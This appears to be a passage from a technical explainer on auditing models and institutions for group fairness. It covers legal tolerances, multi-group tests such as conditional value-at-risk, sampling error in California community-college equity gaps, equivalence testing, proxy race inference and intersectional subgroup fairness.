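Some tolerances come from regulators, such as the thresholds that US states set for special education. Many researchers borrow the 80% threshold from the four-fifths guideline to decide whether a model is fair. Fairlearn's documentation calls this a misuse, since the guideline has no validity outside US federal employment law. A lender or hospital whose model meets the threshold may also wrongly conclude that it is safe from legal action.

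EU law sets no numerical threshold that could serve as the tolerance. According to the review of case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), the European Court of Justice usually relies on phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". In *Seymour-Smith*, for example, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British requirement of two years' employment. The court thought this 8.5-point difference was too small on its face, but said a smaller disparity could count if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period.

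When the court has relied on percentages, it has often used the make-up of the affected group instead of the rates. In *Moreno* it found discrimination where at least 80% of those affected were women, and in two cases about part-time workers the figures were 87% and 87.9%. In another case, the court's adviser, Advocate General Léger, thought 60% would probably be "quite insufficient".

These percentages can't serve as tolerances for a gap until the auditor knows the size of the group. If women make up a share $w$ of everyone under the rule and a share $c$ of those it affects, the one-versus-rest ratio is

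$$\rho = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

When half the workforce is female and 80% of the people a rule affects are women, the rule affects women four times as often as men. If the share is 60%, it affects them 1.5 times as often. But when women make up 80% of the workforce, they would be 80% of those affected even if the rule affected women and men at equal rates.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* describes the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, as lowering the threshold for minorities in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*. In that case, Roma children made up 50–90% of special school classes but only about 2% of the population. By the same formula, even a 50% share would mean that Roma children were 49 times as likely as others to be in such a class, if the 2% figure also holds for children. The threshold is therefore lower than the 80% in *Moreno* only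 as a percentage of the people affected.

An auditor without a legal threshold has to choose one, and the choice should depend on how common the outcome is. Five points may be reasonable when about half of applicants succeed, but it is far too wide for a rare outcome. Suppose an employer promotes 4% of its staff but nobody from a category that makes up 10% of them. The rate for the rest is 4.4%, so the category's gap is −4.4 points, which is within the five-point tolerance. A tolerance based on the ratio of the two rates would be better in this case.

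The tolerance may also have to be stricter than the disparity the auditor is willing to accept. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions such as lending, where the lender can observe repayment only for people who receive a loan. It summarises the gaps among many groups by the maximum difference between any two, and derives conditions that keep the true difference below a limit $\omega$. For equal opportunity, the observed difference can be at most half of $\omega$, because the other half has to cover an error term. To keep the true difference within 10 points, a lender would need an observed difference of 5 points or less. Even then, the two groups furthest apart in the observed data may not be the two with the largest true difference.

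Lum and colleagues add that no measurement can show whether a disparity is acceptable or whether the analyst has chosen the right groups. An auditor can at least set the summary and the tolerance before seeing the results, so that a lender cannot pick whichever combination it passes.

### Conditional value-at-risk for very many groups

The worst case becomes hard to measure when an auditor combines several attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes form 1,024 groups, and many of them will have few records or none. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) propose a compromise between the maximum and the average. Their measure, conditional value-at-risk, comes from finance, where it gives the average loss in the worst outcomes. Here it is roughly the average disparity among the worst-affected groups.

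The auditor gives each group a weight $w_k$, which can be its share of the population or the same for every group. The disparity is the group's distance from the weighted average rate, $d_k = \lvert r_k - r \rvert$, instead of its gap from the rest, but with 1,024 equal groups the two differ by only about 0.1%. The auditor then chooses a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \max_{Q} \sum_{k \in Q} w_k d_k,$$

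where $Q$ can be any set of groups whose weights add up to at most $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the average over all groups, and a value close enough to 1 gives the maximum. The result is never greater than the maximum.

Suppose there are 100 groups with equal weights, one with a rate of 10% and the others with 50%. The average rate is 49.6%, so one group is 39.6 points away from it and the other 99 are 0.4 points away. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the measure averages the ten largest distances and gives 4.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the simple average and 39.6 for the maximum. This compromise is more sensitive than the simple average, but the dataset would still pass with a tolerance of 5 points.

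In return, the auditor needs far fewer records for conditional value-at-risk than for the maximum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that reliably distinguishing a maximum distance of zero from a maximum distance of at least $\varepsilon$ takes a number of records proportional to $m/\varepsilon^2$ when the $m$ groups are equally common. For conditional value-at-risk, with $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ fixed, the number grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. Going from 10,000 groups to a million therefore multiplies the records needed by 100 for the maximum, but by no more than about 10 for conditional value-at-risk.

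The test needs fewer records because it estimates the variance of the rates between groups, not each group's rate, and compares that variance with $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon^2/2$. This requires at least two records from some groups. When the groups are equally common, a random sample starts to include two records from the same group after roughly $\sqrt{m}$ records. If the auditor can instead pick groups and then collect records from each, and no group has much weight, the number of records needed doesn't depend on $m$. It is at most proportional to $1/(\varepsilon^4(1-\alpha)^2)$, but that expression equals a million when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$.

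Monteiro Paes and colleagues simulated 1,024 groups, a fifth with a rate of 5% and the rest with 50%. They scored each test by the area under its curve of false negatives against false positives, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The test of the maximum scored above 0.3 at every sample size tested, up to 1,500 records, while the new test scored below 0.2 with 300. This set-up suits the new test because disadvantage that affects a fifth of the groups greatly increases the variance, but a single badly treated group would be much harder to detect.

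They also calculate how many groups an auditor could test with 50,000 records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The limit is about 200,000 groups for the maximum and 39 million for conditional value-at-risk with $\alpha = 0.9$, which correspond to combinations of roughly 17 and 25 yes-or-no attributes. Both limits are for a test that may be wrong up to 45% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. No test can achieve even that accuracy with more groups, and staying within the limit does not guarantee it.

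If conditional value-at-risk exceeds $\varepsilon$, at least one group's distance must exceed it too. But a small group's distance may still be well above $\varepsilon$ when conditional value-at-risk is within it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise auditors to use the largest $\alpha$ that their data allow.

The method doesn't suit an attribute with a handful of large categories. In the loan data with $\alpha = 0.9$, the set $Q$ can hold at most 10% of applicants, so it can't include Muslims, who make up 20%. The resulting 7.7 points come entirely from Christians and Jains, the two religions with the highest approval rates. With seven religions, an auditor can calculate all seven gaps instead.

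## Separating real gaps from sampling error

A tolerance is of little use unless the auditor knows how much of a gap could be due to chance. Even if every student at a college were equally likely to continue their studies, some ethnic groups would have higher continuation rates than others in any given year. Statisticians call this random variation sampling error, and it is largest in small groups.

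Sampling error matters even when a college has a record of every student. The gaps in those records describe that year exactly, but a college usually wants to know about the teaching and support behind them, which will produce different records next year. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) takes this approach to training datasets, and estimates the uncertainty about the fairness of the process that generated the data.

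### California's "percentage point gap minus one"

A California law, AB 504, required the state's community colleges to use at least one common method for finding groups of students with worse outcomes. The method they adopted subtracted the overall rate from each group's rate, as the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office describes in *Percentage Point Gap Method*. Sosa (2017) warns in *Using Disproportionate Impact Methods to Identify Equity Gaps* that this hides the gaps of large groups.

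In Sosa's figures from Fullerton College, Hispanic students were 51% of the total and passed their courses at a rate of 63.6%, 2.7 points below the overall rate of 66.3%. Some colleges used a cut-off of 3 points and would have missed this gap. All other students passed at a rate of 69.0%, so the one-versus-rest gap was −5.4 points.

The state switched to comparing each group with all other students in the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Methodology Note 2022 Update* (2022). "Minus one" means leaving the group itself out of the comparison. The method then sets a margin of error for each group,

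$$E_k = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}},$$

where $r_k$ is the group's rate and $n_k$ its number of students. The square root is the standard error of the group's rate, which measures how much the rate typically varies by chance, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. If the formula gives less than 2 points, the college uses 2 points instead, so that a very large group isn't flagged for a trivial gap. A college flags a group as behind if its gap is $-E_k$ or lower, and as ahead if its gap is $E_k$ or higher.

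The worked example uses persistence rates, the percentage of students who continue their studies.

| Group | Students | Persistence rate | All other students | Gap (points) | Margin | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 80 | 40.0% | 52.2% | −12.2 | 10.7 | Behind |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | 17 | 29.4% | 52.0% | −22.6 | 21.7 | Behind |
| Asian | 112 | 61.6% | 51.5% | +10.1 | 9.0 | Ahead |
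| Filipino | 36 | 66.7% | 51.7% | +15.0 | 15.4 | None |
| Hispanic | 761 | 46.9% | 53.4% | −6.5 | 3.5 | Behind |
| Pacific Islander | 13 | 38.5% | 51.9% | −13.5 | 26.4 | None |
| White | 1,978 | 53.3% | 49.6% | +3.7 | 2.2 | Ahead |
| All | 3,182 | 51.9% | | | | |

The percentages imply that 1,651 students persisted, and recalculating from the implied counts reproduces every figure in the table. The accompanying text gives the Hispanic gap as −6.6, but the counts give −6.54, so the table's figure is correct.

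The data are probably illustrative, because four of the seven groups and the total have the same sizes and rates in the older method's example, where the rates are for course completion instead of persistence. The older method flagged only Hispanic students as behind. American Indian and Alaska Native students had almost the same gap under both methods, −22.5 and −22.6 points, but their older margin was 24 points because it assumed a rate of 50% for every group. They are therefore flagged now because of the new margin, not the new comparison group.

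The seven groups add up to 2,997 students, so 185 of the 3,182 are missing from the table. They count among "all other students" for every group but have no gap of their own. The totals imply that 105 of them persisted, a rate of 56.8%, or 5.2 points above everyone else. The margin of error for this gap is 7.4 points, including the sampling error of the rest, so the method would not have flagged them. But the table doesn't show who they are, and a college that wants a gap for every student's group would need to add a row for them.

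### The rest has sampling error too

The margin treats the rate of all other students as if it were known exactly. In fact it varies by chance as well, and the variances of two independent rates add up when one is subtracted from the other. The standard error of a one-versus-rest gap is therefore

$$SE(g_k) = \sqrt{\frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k} + \frac{r_{\text{rest}(k)}(1-r_{\text{rest}(k)})}{N-n_k}}.$$

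Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, derive a test for this gap that includes both sources of error.

The second term has little effect for a small group, because the rest is so large, but it is larger than the first for White students, because there are 1,978 of them and only 1,204 others. The standard error is 1.1 points for White students' own rate, 1.4 for the others' rate and 1.8 for the gap. Including the second term therefore raises the margin from 2.2 to 3.6 points, and White students' gap of 3.7 points is slightly more than that.

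The smaller margin would cause many false alarms. If White students had the same underlying persistence rate as everyone else, a margin of 2.2 points would flag them as ahead or behind about 23% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For Hispanic students, the false-alarm rate would be about 9%. The 2022 method stopped the overall average from masking large groups' gaps, but its margin is least accurate for those groups.

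The formula also assumes that the records are independent. If a student appears once for every course they take, 1,000 records contain less information than records from 1,000 different students would, and the margin is too small. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) uses hospital data in which 19,938 stays came from 13,998 patients, so it calculates uncertainty intervals by resampling patients instead of stays.

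### A flag based on 17 students

The method flags American Indian and Alaska Native students because 5 of 17 persisted. If a sixth had persisted, their gap would have been −16.7 points with a margin of 22.7, and the method would not have flagged them.

The margin relies on a normal curve, which is a poor approximation for 17 people. Fisher's exact test doesn't need the curve because it counts the possible results of picking 17 of the 3,182 students at random, ignoring ethnicity. It adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more likely than the observed one, which here means 5 or fewer persisting students, or 13 or more. The total is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the group doesn't really differ from the others. It is about 0.087, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the group is no longer flagged.

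The published margin flags a group of 17 in exactly the same cases, so its false alarm rate for such a group is about 9%, not 5%.

The formula fails when nobody in a group has the outcome, because a rate of zero makes the calculated margin zero. The 2-point minimum then applies. If 5% of all other students transfer to a university but none of the 15 students in a group do, the method flags the group for a gap of −5 points. Yet if each of those 15 students had a 5% chance of transferring, there would still be a 46% chance that none of them did.

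Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method when either the group or the rest contains fewer than 30 people with the outcome or fewer than 30 without it. The method starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, then uses the data to update those plausibilities and find a range that contains the gap with 95% probability. For American Indian and Alaska Native students, the range is roughly −39 to +2 points. It includes zero, as the exact test would suggest, but also extends to a very large disadvantage.

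Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a model refuses 90% of people overall, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the model refuses all of them. Sosa advises caution with groups under 50 and great caution with groups under 30. The federal special education rule also lets states skip small groups.

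Combining several years of data is usually better than dropping a group. If 15 of 51 American Indian and Alaska Native students persisted in three years of combined data, the rate would still be 29.4%, but the margin of error would fall to about 12.5 points, and a gap of −22.6 points would be clear evidence of a difference. However, a three-year average can hide a recent change.

### Seven tests at once

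A test at the 95% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. Seven independent tests would have a $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%, chance of at least one false alarm. One-versus-rest gaps are not independent, so this figure is only a guide, but the chance can't exceed 35% if each test's false alarm rate is really 5%. The colleges also apply the method to gender, age, disability and other characteristics, and to several outcomes, so a typical report is likely to contain some false flags.

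The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With seven tests, a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, which means the gap must be at least 2.69 standard errors from zero. The next table includes the sampling error of the rest. Its last column gives intervals that, if the normal approximation holds, contain all seven true gaps at least 95% of the time.

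| Group | Gap (points) | Corrected margin for one test | p-value | Interval for all seven at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | −12.2 | 10.9 | 0.028 | −27.1 to +2.7 |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | −22.6 | 21.7 | 0.042 | −52.4 to +7.2 |
| Asian | +10.1 | 9.2 | 0.031 | −2.5 to +22.7 |
| Filipino | +15.0 | 15.5 | 0.059 | −6.3 to +36.2 |
| Hispanic | −6.5 | 4.1 | 0.002 | −12.1 to −1.0 |
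| Pacific Islander | −13.5 | 26.5 | 0.32 | −49.9 to +22.9 |
| White | +3.7 | 3.6 | 0.043 | −1.2 to +8.6 |

Only the Hispanic gap survives. (The p-value of 0.042 for American Indian and Alaska Native students uses the normal curve. Their interval also shows how badly the curve fits, since a gap of −52.4 would require a persistence rate below zero.)

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other groups are equal. The chi-square test asks a single question, whether all the groups could have the same underlying rate, and adds up the evidence from all of them:

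$$X^2 = \sum_k \frac{n_k (r_k - r)^2}{r(1-r)}.$$

For the 2,997 students in the seven groups, $r$ is 51.6% and $X^2$ is 25.3. If the underlying rates were equal, an $X^2$ this high would occur only about 3 times in 10,000. Adding the 185 missing students as an eighth group gives almost the same probability. This directly tests the process behind the data, which clearly does not satisfy demographic parity.

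The test doesn't show which groups differ. Hispanic students contribute about a quarter of the total, and Asian and African American students about a sixth each, so the evidence is spread over several groups and is inconclusive for each one alone.

Hispanic students make up 63% of the comparison group for White students. Among the other students in that group, 54.2% persisted, compared with 53.3% of White students. White students are therefore ahead of the comparison group only because it includes so many Hispanic students, so the two flags largely describe the same difference.

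#### Picking the most extreme groups

Testing only the highest and lowest groups still has the multiple-testing problem, because the analyst has picked the most extreme of 21 pairs. Filipino and American Indian/Alaska Native students are 37 points apart, and an ordinary test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.006. Multiplying by 21 to account for the number of pairs gives 0.13. Zhang and Chu include this kind of test in their study because auditors might use it, but they warn that its p-values are too small.

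Lum and colleagues show that many summary measures of inequality are biased upwards, especially when some groups are small, because random differences between groups add to the measured inequality. If all seven groups had the same underlying persistence rate, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates would still average roughly 22 points with groups of these sizes. More than half of the observed 37-point gap could therefore be noise, although the chi-square test shows that some of the inequality is real.

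### Why "not significant" doesn't mean equal

In the California example, no group can have a gap of exactly zero. The overall rate is 1,651/3,182, and these numbers have no common factor, so no group smaller than the whole college can have the same rate. Even when an exact match is possible, it is unlikely. Two groups of 500, each with a true rate of 50%, would have the same number of successes only about 2.5% of the time.

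Accepting any gap that isn't statistically significant makes real gaps easier to miss in groups with little data. Pacific Islander students have a gap of −13.5 points, twice the size of the Hispanic gap, but with 13 students the result is compatible with a large disadvantage, no difference or a considerable advantage.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a rule of this kind in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*. They test whether all the gaps between the groups and a target, such as the overall average, are zero, and issue a "certificate of fairness" if the test doesn't reject that hypothesis. Their test handles many groups together without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution, but failing to reject the hypothesis isn't enough to certify fairness. If the California example had a quarter as many students with the same rates, its chi-square statistic would fall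 to 6.3 and the p-value would rise to 0.39. Under this rule, the college would then receive a certificate even though its gaps hadn't changed.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, object to significance tests for this reason, and also because a very large dataset makes even a trivial gap significant. They recommend equivalence testing, which medicines regulators use to check that two drugs have similar enough effects. The test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the organisation passes only if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption.

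In practice, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval and compares it with the tolerance. The level is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the tolerance, and each allows a 5% error. Huang and Hooker distinguish three results:

- **Pass:** the whole interval is within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval is partly inside and partly outside.

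With a tolerance of 5 points, all seven groups in the California example fall into the last category. The interval for White students is +0.7 to +6.7 points, and the one for Hispanic students is −9.9 to −3.1. The data clearly show that persistence rates are unequal, but not whether any particular group's gap is larger than 5 points.

Small groups can rarely pass. When rates are near 50% and the rest is very large, a group needs at least 271 students to pass a 5-point tolerance, even if its observed gap is zero. It needs about 860 to have an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero. In the example, only the White group is that large.

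The main argument against equivalence testing is that a small college could treat everyone equally and never be able to prove it. Huang and Hooker answer that a regulator should place the burden of proof on the firm, and that insufficient information should lead to more data collection instead of a verdict. That is reasonable for an insurer that can supply thousands of price quotes, but less so for a college with 13 Pacific Islander students. The college can still report the interval, which is more honest than reporting a pass or a fail.

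An auditor who requires every group to pass doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. If one group's true gap exceeds the tolerance, that group has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the dataset has at most a 5% chance too. The auditor needs the correction when picking out individual groups and making a claim about each.

Factors other than sampling error can also reverse results close to the tolerance. Zhang and Chu kept their models and data fixed but changed the numerical precision of the calculations, as companies do to run models more cheaply. Of 60 pass-or-fail results with a 5-point tolerance, 17 had a 95% interval that included the tolerance. The change in precision reversed 6 of those 17 and none of the other 43. They found this pattern after seeing the data, and it didn't hold in every further test, but it is a good reason to publish the interval along with the pass-or-fail result.

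### Proving that a gap is too large

Under California's 2-point minimum, a college can flag a group without good evidence that its true gap exceeds 2 points, so the minimum doesn't work as a tolerance. Suppose a group of 5,000 students has a gap of −2.1 points. The calculated margin is 1.4 points, so the minimum applies and the college flags the group. The 95% interval is −3.5 to −0.7, which is good evidence that the group is behind but very weak evidence that it is more than 2 points behind.

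Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test directly whether a gap exceeds the tolerance. In their stricter procedure, they calculate a lower limit for the size of the gap and declare a violation only if that limit is above the tolerance. For the Hispanic disadvantage, a simple version using the normal curve gives a limit of 3.1 points, which is enough to declare a violation of a 2-point tolerance but not of a 5-point one. A Bonferroni correction for seven groups lowers the limit to 1.5 points, which is below both tolerances.

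They also offer more sensitive procedures for early warnings, where missing a real problem is worse than investigating a false alarm. When the true gap is exactly at the tolerance, the strict procedure wrongly flags a violation 5% of the time in large samples. The most sensitive procedure does so about 13% of the time with the settings in their simulations. They stress that such a warning is not proof of a violation.

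This distinction partly justifies California's method. A college that uses the flags to decide which students to talk to first can tolerate some false alarms, and a strict correction would make it overlook African American students, who are 12 points behind. But the flags would be weak grounds for a penalty or a public accusation.

### Guarantees for many groups

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed methods for both purposes. To make reliable statements about every group at once, they use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples of the same size from the existing records, with replacement. For each sample, they recalculate the gaps and record the largest error after scaling for group size. The 95th percentile of these largest errors sets the width of all the intervals. Recalculating the gaps together accounts for the connections between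 them, as when a low rate for Hispanic students raises the gap for White students. The Bonferroni correction ignores these connections, so its intervals can be wider than necessary.

The guarantee holds only approximately in small samples. In one simulation, intervals that should have been right 90% of the time were right 84% of the time with 100 records and 88% with 1,600. To guard against errors in very small groups, the recommended version widens the intervals for groups below a chosen share of the records, such as 1%. In the California example, American Indian/Alaska Native and Pacific Islander students are both below 1%.

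An interval can also help settle a claim that a significance test leaves unclear. In the COMPAS dispute, the developer argued that a high-risk label was no less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones. Cherian and Candès found support for this claim: with 90% confidence, among defendants with the label, Black defendants were at least 1.9 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants.

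Cherian and Candès use a less strict guarantee for flagging groups because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance of fairness. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the $i$-th with the threshold $iq/m$, where $q$ is the permitted rate. It flags the last group whose p-value is at or below its threshold and every group before it.

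In the California example, controlling the false discovery rate at 5% flags only the Hispanic gap, as Bonferroni does. At 10%, the rate Cherian and Candès use for COMPAS, the procedure also flags African American, Asian and White students if the analyst uses exact tests for the small groups. With the normal approximation, it also flags Filipino and American Indian/Alaska Native students. The same data can therefore yield one, four or six flagged groups, so a college should choose the error rate and the test in advance, along with the tolerance.

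## Merged, overlapping and intersecting categories

The calculations so far take the categories as given, but a different choice of categories can produce different gaps from the same decisions. Suppose a lender approves 50% of all applicants, and a category containing 20% of the applicants also has an approval rate of 50%. Its gap is zero. If that category is split into two equal halves with approval rates of 70% and 30%, their gaps are +22.2 and −22.2 percentage points.

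Merging adds up the extra or missing approvals of the parts. As a fraction of all records, these are $w_k(1-w_k)g_k$, so merging categories $a$ and $b$ gives

$$g_{a+b} = \frac{w_a(1-w_a)\,g_a + w_b(1-w_b)\,g_b}{(w_a+w_b)(1-w_a-w_b)}.$$

When categories are merged, gaps with opposite signs offset each other, while gaps with the same sign can combine into a larger one. Four equally large categories with rates of 30%, 30%, 60% and 60% each have a one-versus-rest gap of 20 points, but merging the equal pairs leaves two categories 30 points apart. Merging never increases the largest pairwise difference, because a merged rate always lies between the rates of its parts.

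Analysts usually merge the smallest categories. In the loan data with seven religions, combining Jains with "Other" gives 155 approvals for 300 applicants, a rate of 51.7% and a gap of +3.5 points. Before the merge, "Other" had the largest negative gap, at −13.4 points, but its applicants now belong to a category with a positive gap.

### "Other", mixed and missing answers

"Other" is a merged category from the start, since its members may have nothing in common except that the form didn't list their religion. The lender might treat several small religions equally badly, or approve nearly everyone from one and nobody from another. Either pattern could produce the same 35%, and an auditor can tell them apart only if the form lets people write in their religion.

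A category for "two or more races" takes people out of the other categories. Suppose a school district identifies disabilities in 20% of its 100 children who are only Black, 30% of its 50 children who are both Black and white, and 10% of its other 850 children. Under the special education rule described earlier, the 50 children count only under "two or more races". The risk ratio is then 1.8 for Black children and 2.7 for children of two or more races, so a state with a threshold of 2.0 would flag the district only for the second group. If the 50 counted as Black instead, the ratio for Black children would be 2.3, and the state would flag the district for them.

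People may also decline to answer. Leaving them out is safe only if they resemble the people who did answer, which an auditor usually can't check. But the auditor can calculate how much they could change the gap. Suppose another 500 loan applicants left their religion blank, and the lender approved 200 of them. The Muslim gap is lowest if all 300 rejected applicants are Muslim and none of the 200 approved ones are, and highest if the reverse is true.

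| | Gap without the blanks | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | −10.4 | −16.8 | −3.1 |
| Other | −13.4 | −40.7 | +31.3 |

Muslims fare worse than everyone else, whatever the missing answers are. For "Other", the missing answers could reverse the result, because the data has five times as many blank answers as people recorded in that category.

### Race and religion inferred from names

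Some organisations have no self-reported data on race. US lenders, for example, generally can't collect applicants' race except for mortgages, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. For each race, the standard method multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that race by the share of that race's population who live in the applicant's area. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A later version also uses first names. Analysts often assign each person to the most probable race.

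Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested the version with first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose stated race was on record.

| Stated race | Voters | Correctly classified | Classified as white | Share of the inferred category that belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 86.1% |
| Black | 433,825 | 64.7% | 32.3% | 73.9% |
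| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79.5% | 13.2% | 74.0% |
| Others | 54,639 | 13.4% | 41.5% | 20.0% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 56.9% | 20.8% | 66.7% |

The method does worst on "Others", whose members share no typical surname or neighbourhood. In Florida, the version without first names classified 85% of all voters correctly but missed 99% of "Others", according to figures from Argyle and Barber that *STRATA* (2025) cites.

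An inferred category's outcome rate is a weighted average of the rates of the true categories its members belong to. Suppose Black voters in North Carolina have a rate of 40%, everyone else has 50%, and classification errors are unrelated to the outcome. The true gap is −10 points, but the gap for inferred Black voters is −6.3 points, because 26% of the voters classified as Black aren't Black and 10% of the other voters are. If "Others" are instead 10 points behind everyone else, their inferred gap is −1.7 points, so an audit with a 5-point tolerance would miss the disparity.

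In practice, errors in inferred race are often related to the outcome, which can make a disparity look larger than it is. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If the errors had only mixed the groups, the difference would have shrunk to $1.71, but by inferred race it was $3.42. Both the inference method and the premiums depend partly on address. Premiums are probably linked more closely to address here than outcomes are in most audits, because the matched premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the differences by inferred race were slightly smaller than those by stated race.

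The error rate also differs between men and women of the same race. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used the records of more than 38 million voters in six states. Surname-based imputation correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. One reason is that many women take their husband's surname. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one, the method correctly classified 10.9% using their current surname and 50.6% using their earlier one.

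These women also differ politically from other women of their race, so the errors don't average out. Even a method designed to correct for errors in inferred race nearly doubled the estimated gap in party support between Asian men and women. An auditor estimating the gap for Asian women would rely on inferred race where it is least accurate.

Names can also indicate religion. *ℓBISG* (2026) infers race in the US and religious sect in Lebanon from lists of typical names, with accuracy comparable to the standard method's. Dasanaike found that marriage still causes errors in Lebanon, but through the address rather than the name, because women keep their family name when they marry and register to vote in their husband's locality.

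### Fairness gerrymandering

An auditor who checks one attribute at a time can miss differences between combinations of attributes, as in the earlier example of four people sorted by sex and age. The next table shows the outcome rates of four groups of equal size.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First race | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Second race | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

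The gaps for race and sex are all zero. But the intersectional groups differ by up to 20 points, and each has a one-versus-rest gap of plus or minus 13.3 points.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named the problem of a model that looks fair on each attribute separately but is unfair to subgroups defined by several attributes. In its extreme example, a model accepts every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. If the four subgroups are the same size, the model accepts half of each race and half of each gender. A developer could do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. A follow-up study on four real datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), found that training a model to be fair on single attributes generally left it unfair to subgroups.

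*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) distinguishes independent constraints, which apply to each attribute separately, from intersectional constraints, which apply to every full combination. Seven religions and two sexes give 9 categories or 14 combinations. With $M$ yes-or-no attributes, there are $2M$ categories and $2^M$ full combinations. An auditor who also wants partial combinations, such as Muslim women of any age, has $3^M$ groups to check, because each attribute can take either value or be left out. For ten attributes, the three counts are 20, 1,024 and 59,049.

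Yang and colleagues prove that satisfying the intersectional constraints also satisfies the independent ones, but that the converse does not hold. The rate for women is an average of the rates for women of each race, so if each of those rates is close to the overall rate, the rate for women is too.

That proof compares each group with the whole population. It also holds for comparisons with the rest if the gaps are exactly zero, but not if the auditor allows a tolerance. Suppose four intersectional groups of equal size, where men of both races have a rate of 60% and women of both races have 40%. Each group has a one-versus-rest gap of 13.3 points, but the gap between men and women is 20 points. With a tolerance of 15 points, all four groups would pass and both sexes would fail. An auditor using one-versus-rest gaps should therefore check the single attributes as well as the combinations.

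The practical obstacle is the lack of data on most combinations. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups for a plausible European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. A dataset of 50,000 people would average 19 per group.

### Weighting each group by its size

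Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by multiplying each group's disparity by its share of the records. A model satisfies their version of demographic parity if

$$w_k\,\lvert r_k - r \rvert \le \gamma$$

for every subgroup $k$, where $\gamma$ is the tolerance. They compare each group with everyone, and the left-hand side is again the group's extra or missing approvals as a fraction of all records.

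In the loan data, this figure is 0.0166 for Muslims and 0.0013 for "Other". With $\gamma = 0.01$, the lender fails the test for Muslims but passes it for "Other", although "Other" is further behind in approvals. Even if the lender refused all 100 applicants in "Other", the figure for that group would be only 0.0048.

The weighting greatly reduces the amount of data an auditor needs. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes, estimating every weighted disparity to within $\varepsilon$ requires a number of records proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, so going from 10 attributes to 20 doubles it. Without the weights, as in the test of the largest distance described earlier, the number of records grows with the number of groups, which rises about a thousandfold for the same increase in attributes.

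Kearns and colleagues prove that searching all those groups for a badly treated one is essentially as hard as learning to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a simple rule such as "Black women" predicts refusals better than guessing, either that group or everyone outside it has an unusual refusal rate. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm solves this problem in every case, but ordinary machine learning methods often work well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used them to train models that approximately equalised false positive rates across a large class of groups defined by 18 attributes.

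Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weights lower the standard of fairness for small groups, which often include the people an audit is meant to protect. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a group with less than 1% of the records has essentially no protection, because no two rates can differ by more than 100 percentage points. Disadvantaged groups are also often under-represented in data, so a group's share of the audit data may be much smaller than its share of the population.

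The weights can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is accurate for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the group's weighted disparity is 0.007 and the model passes. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the disparity becomes 0.14 and the model fails, even if both accuracy figures stay the same.

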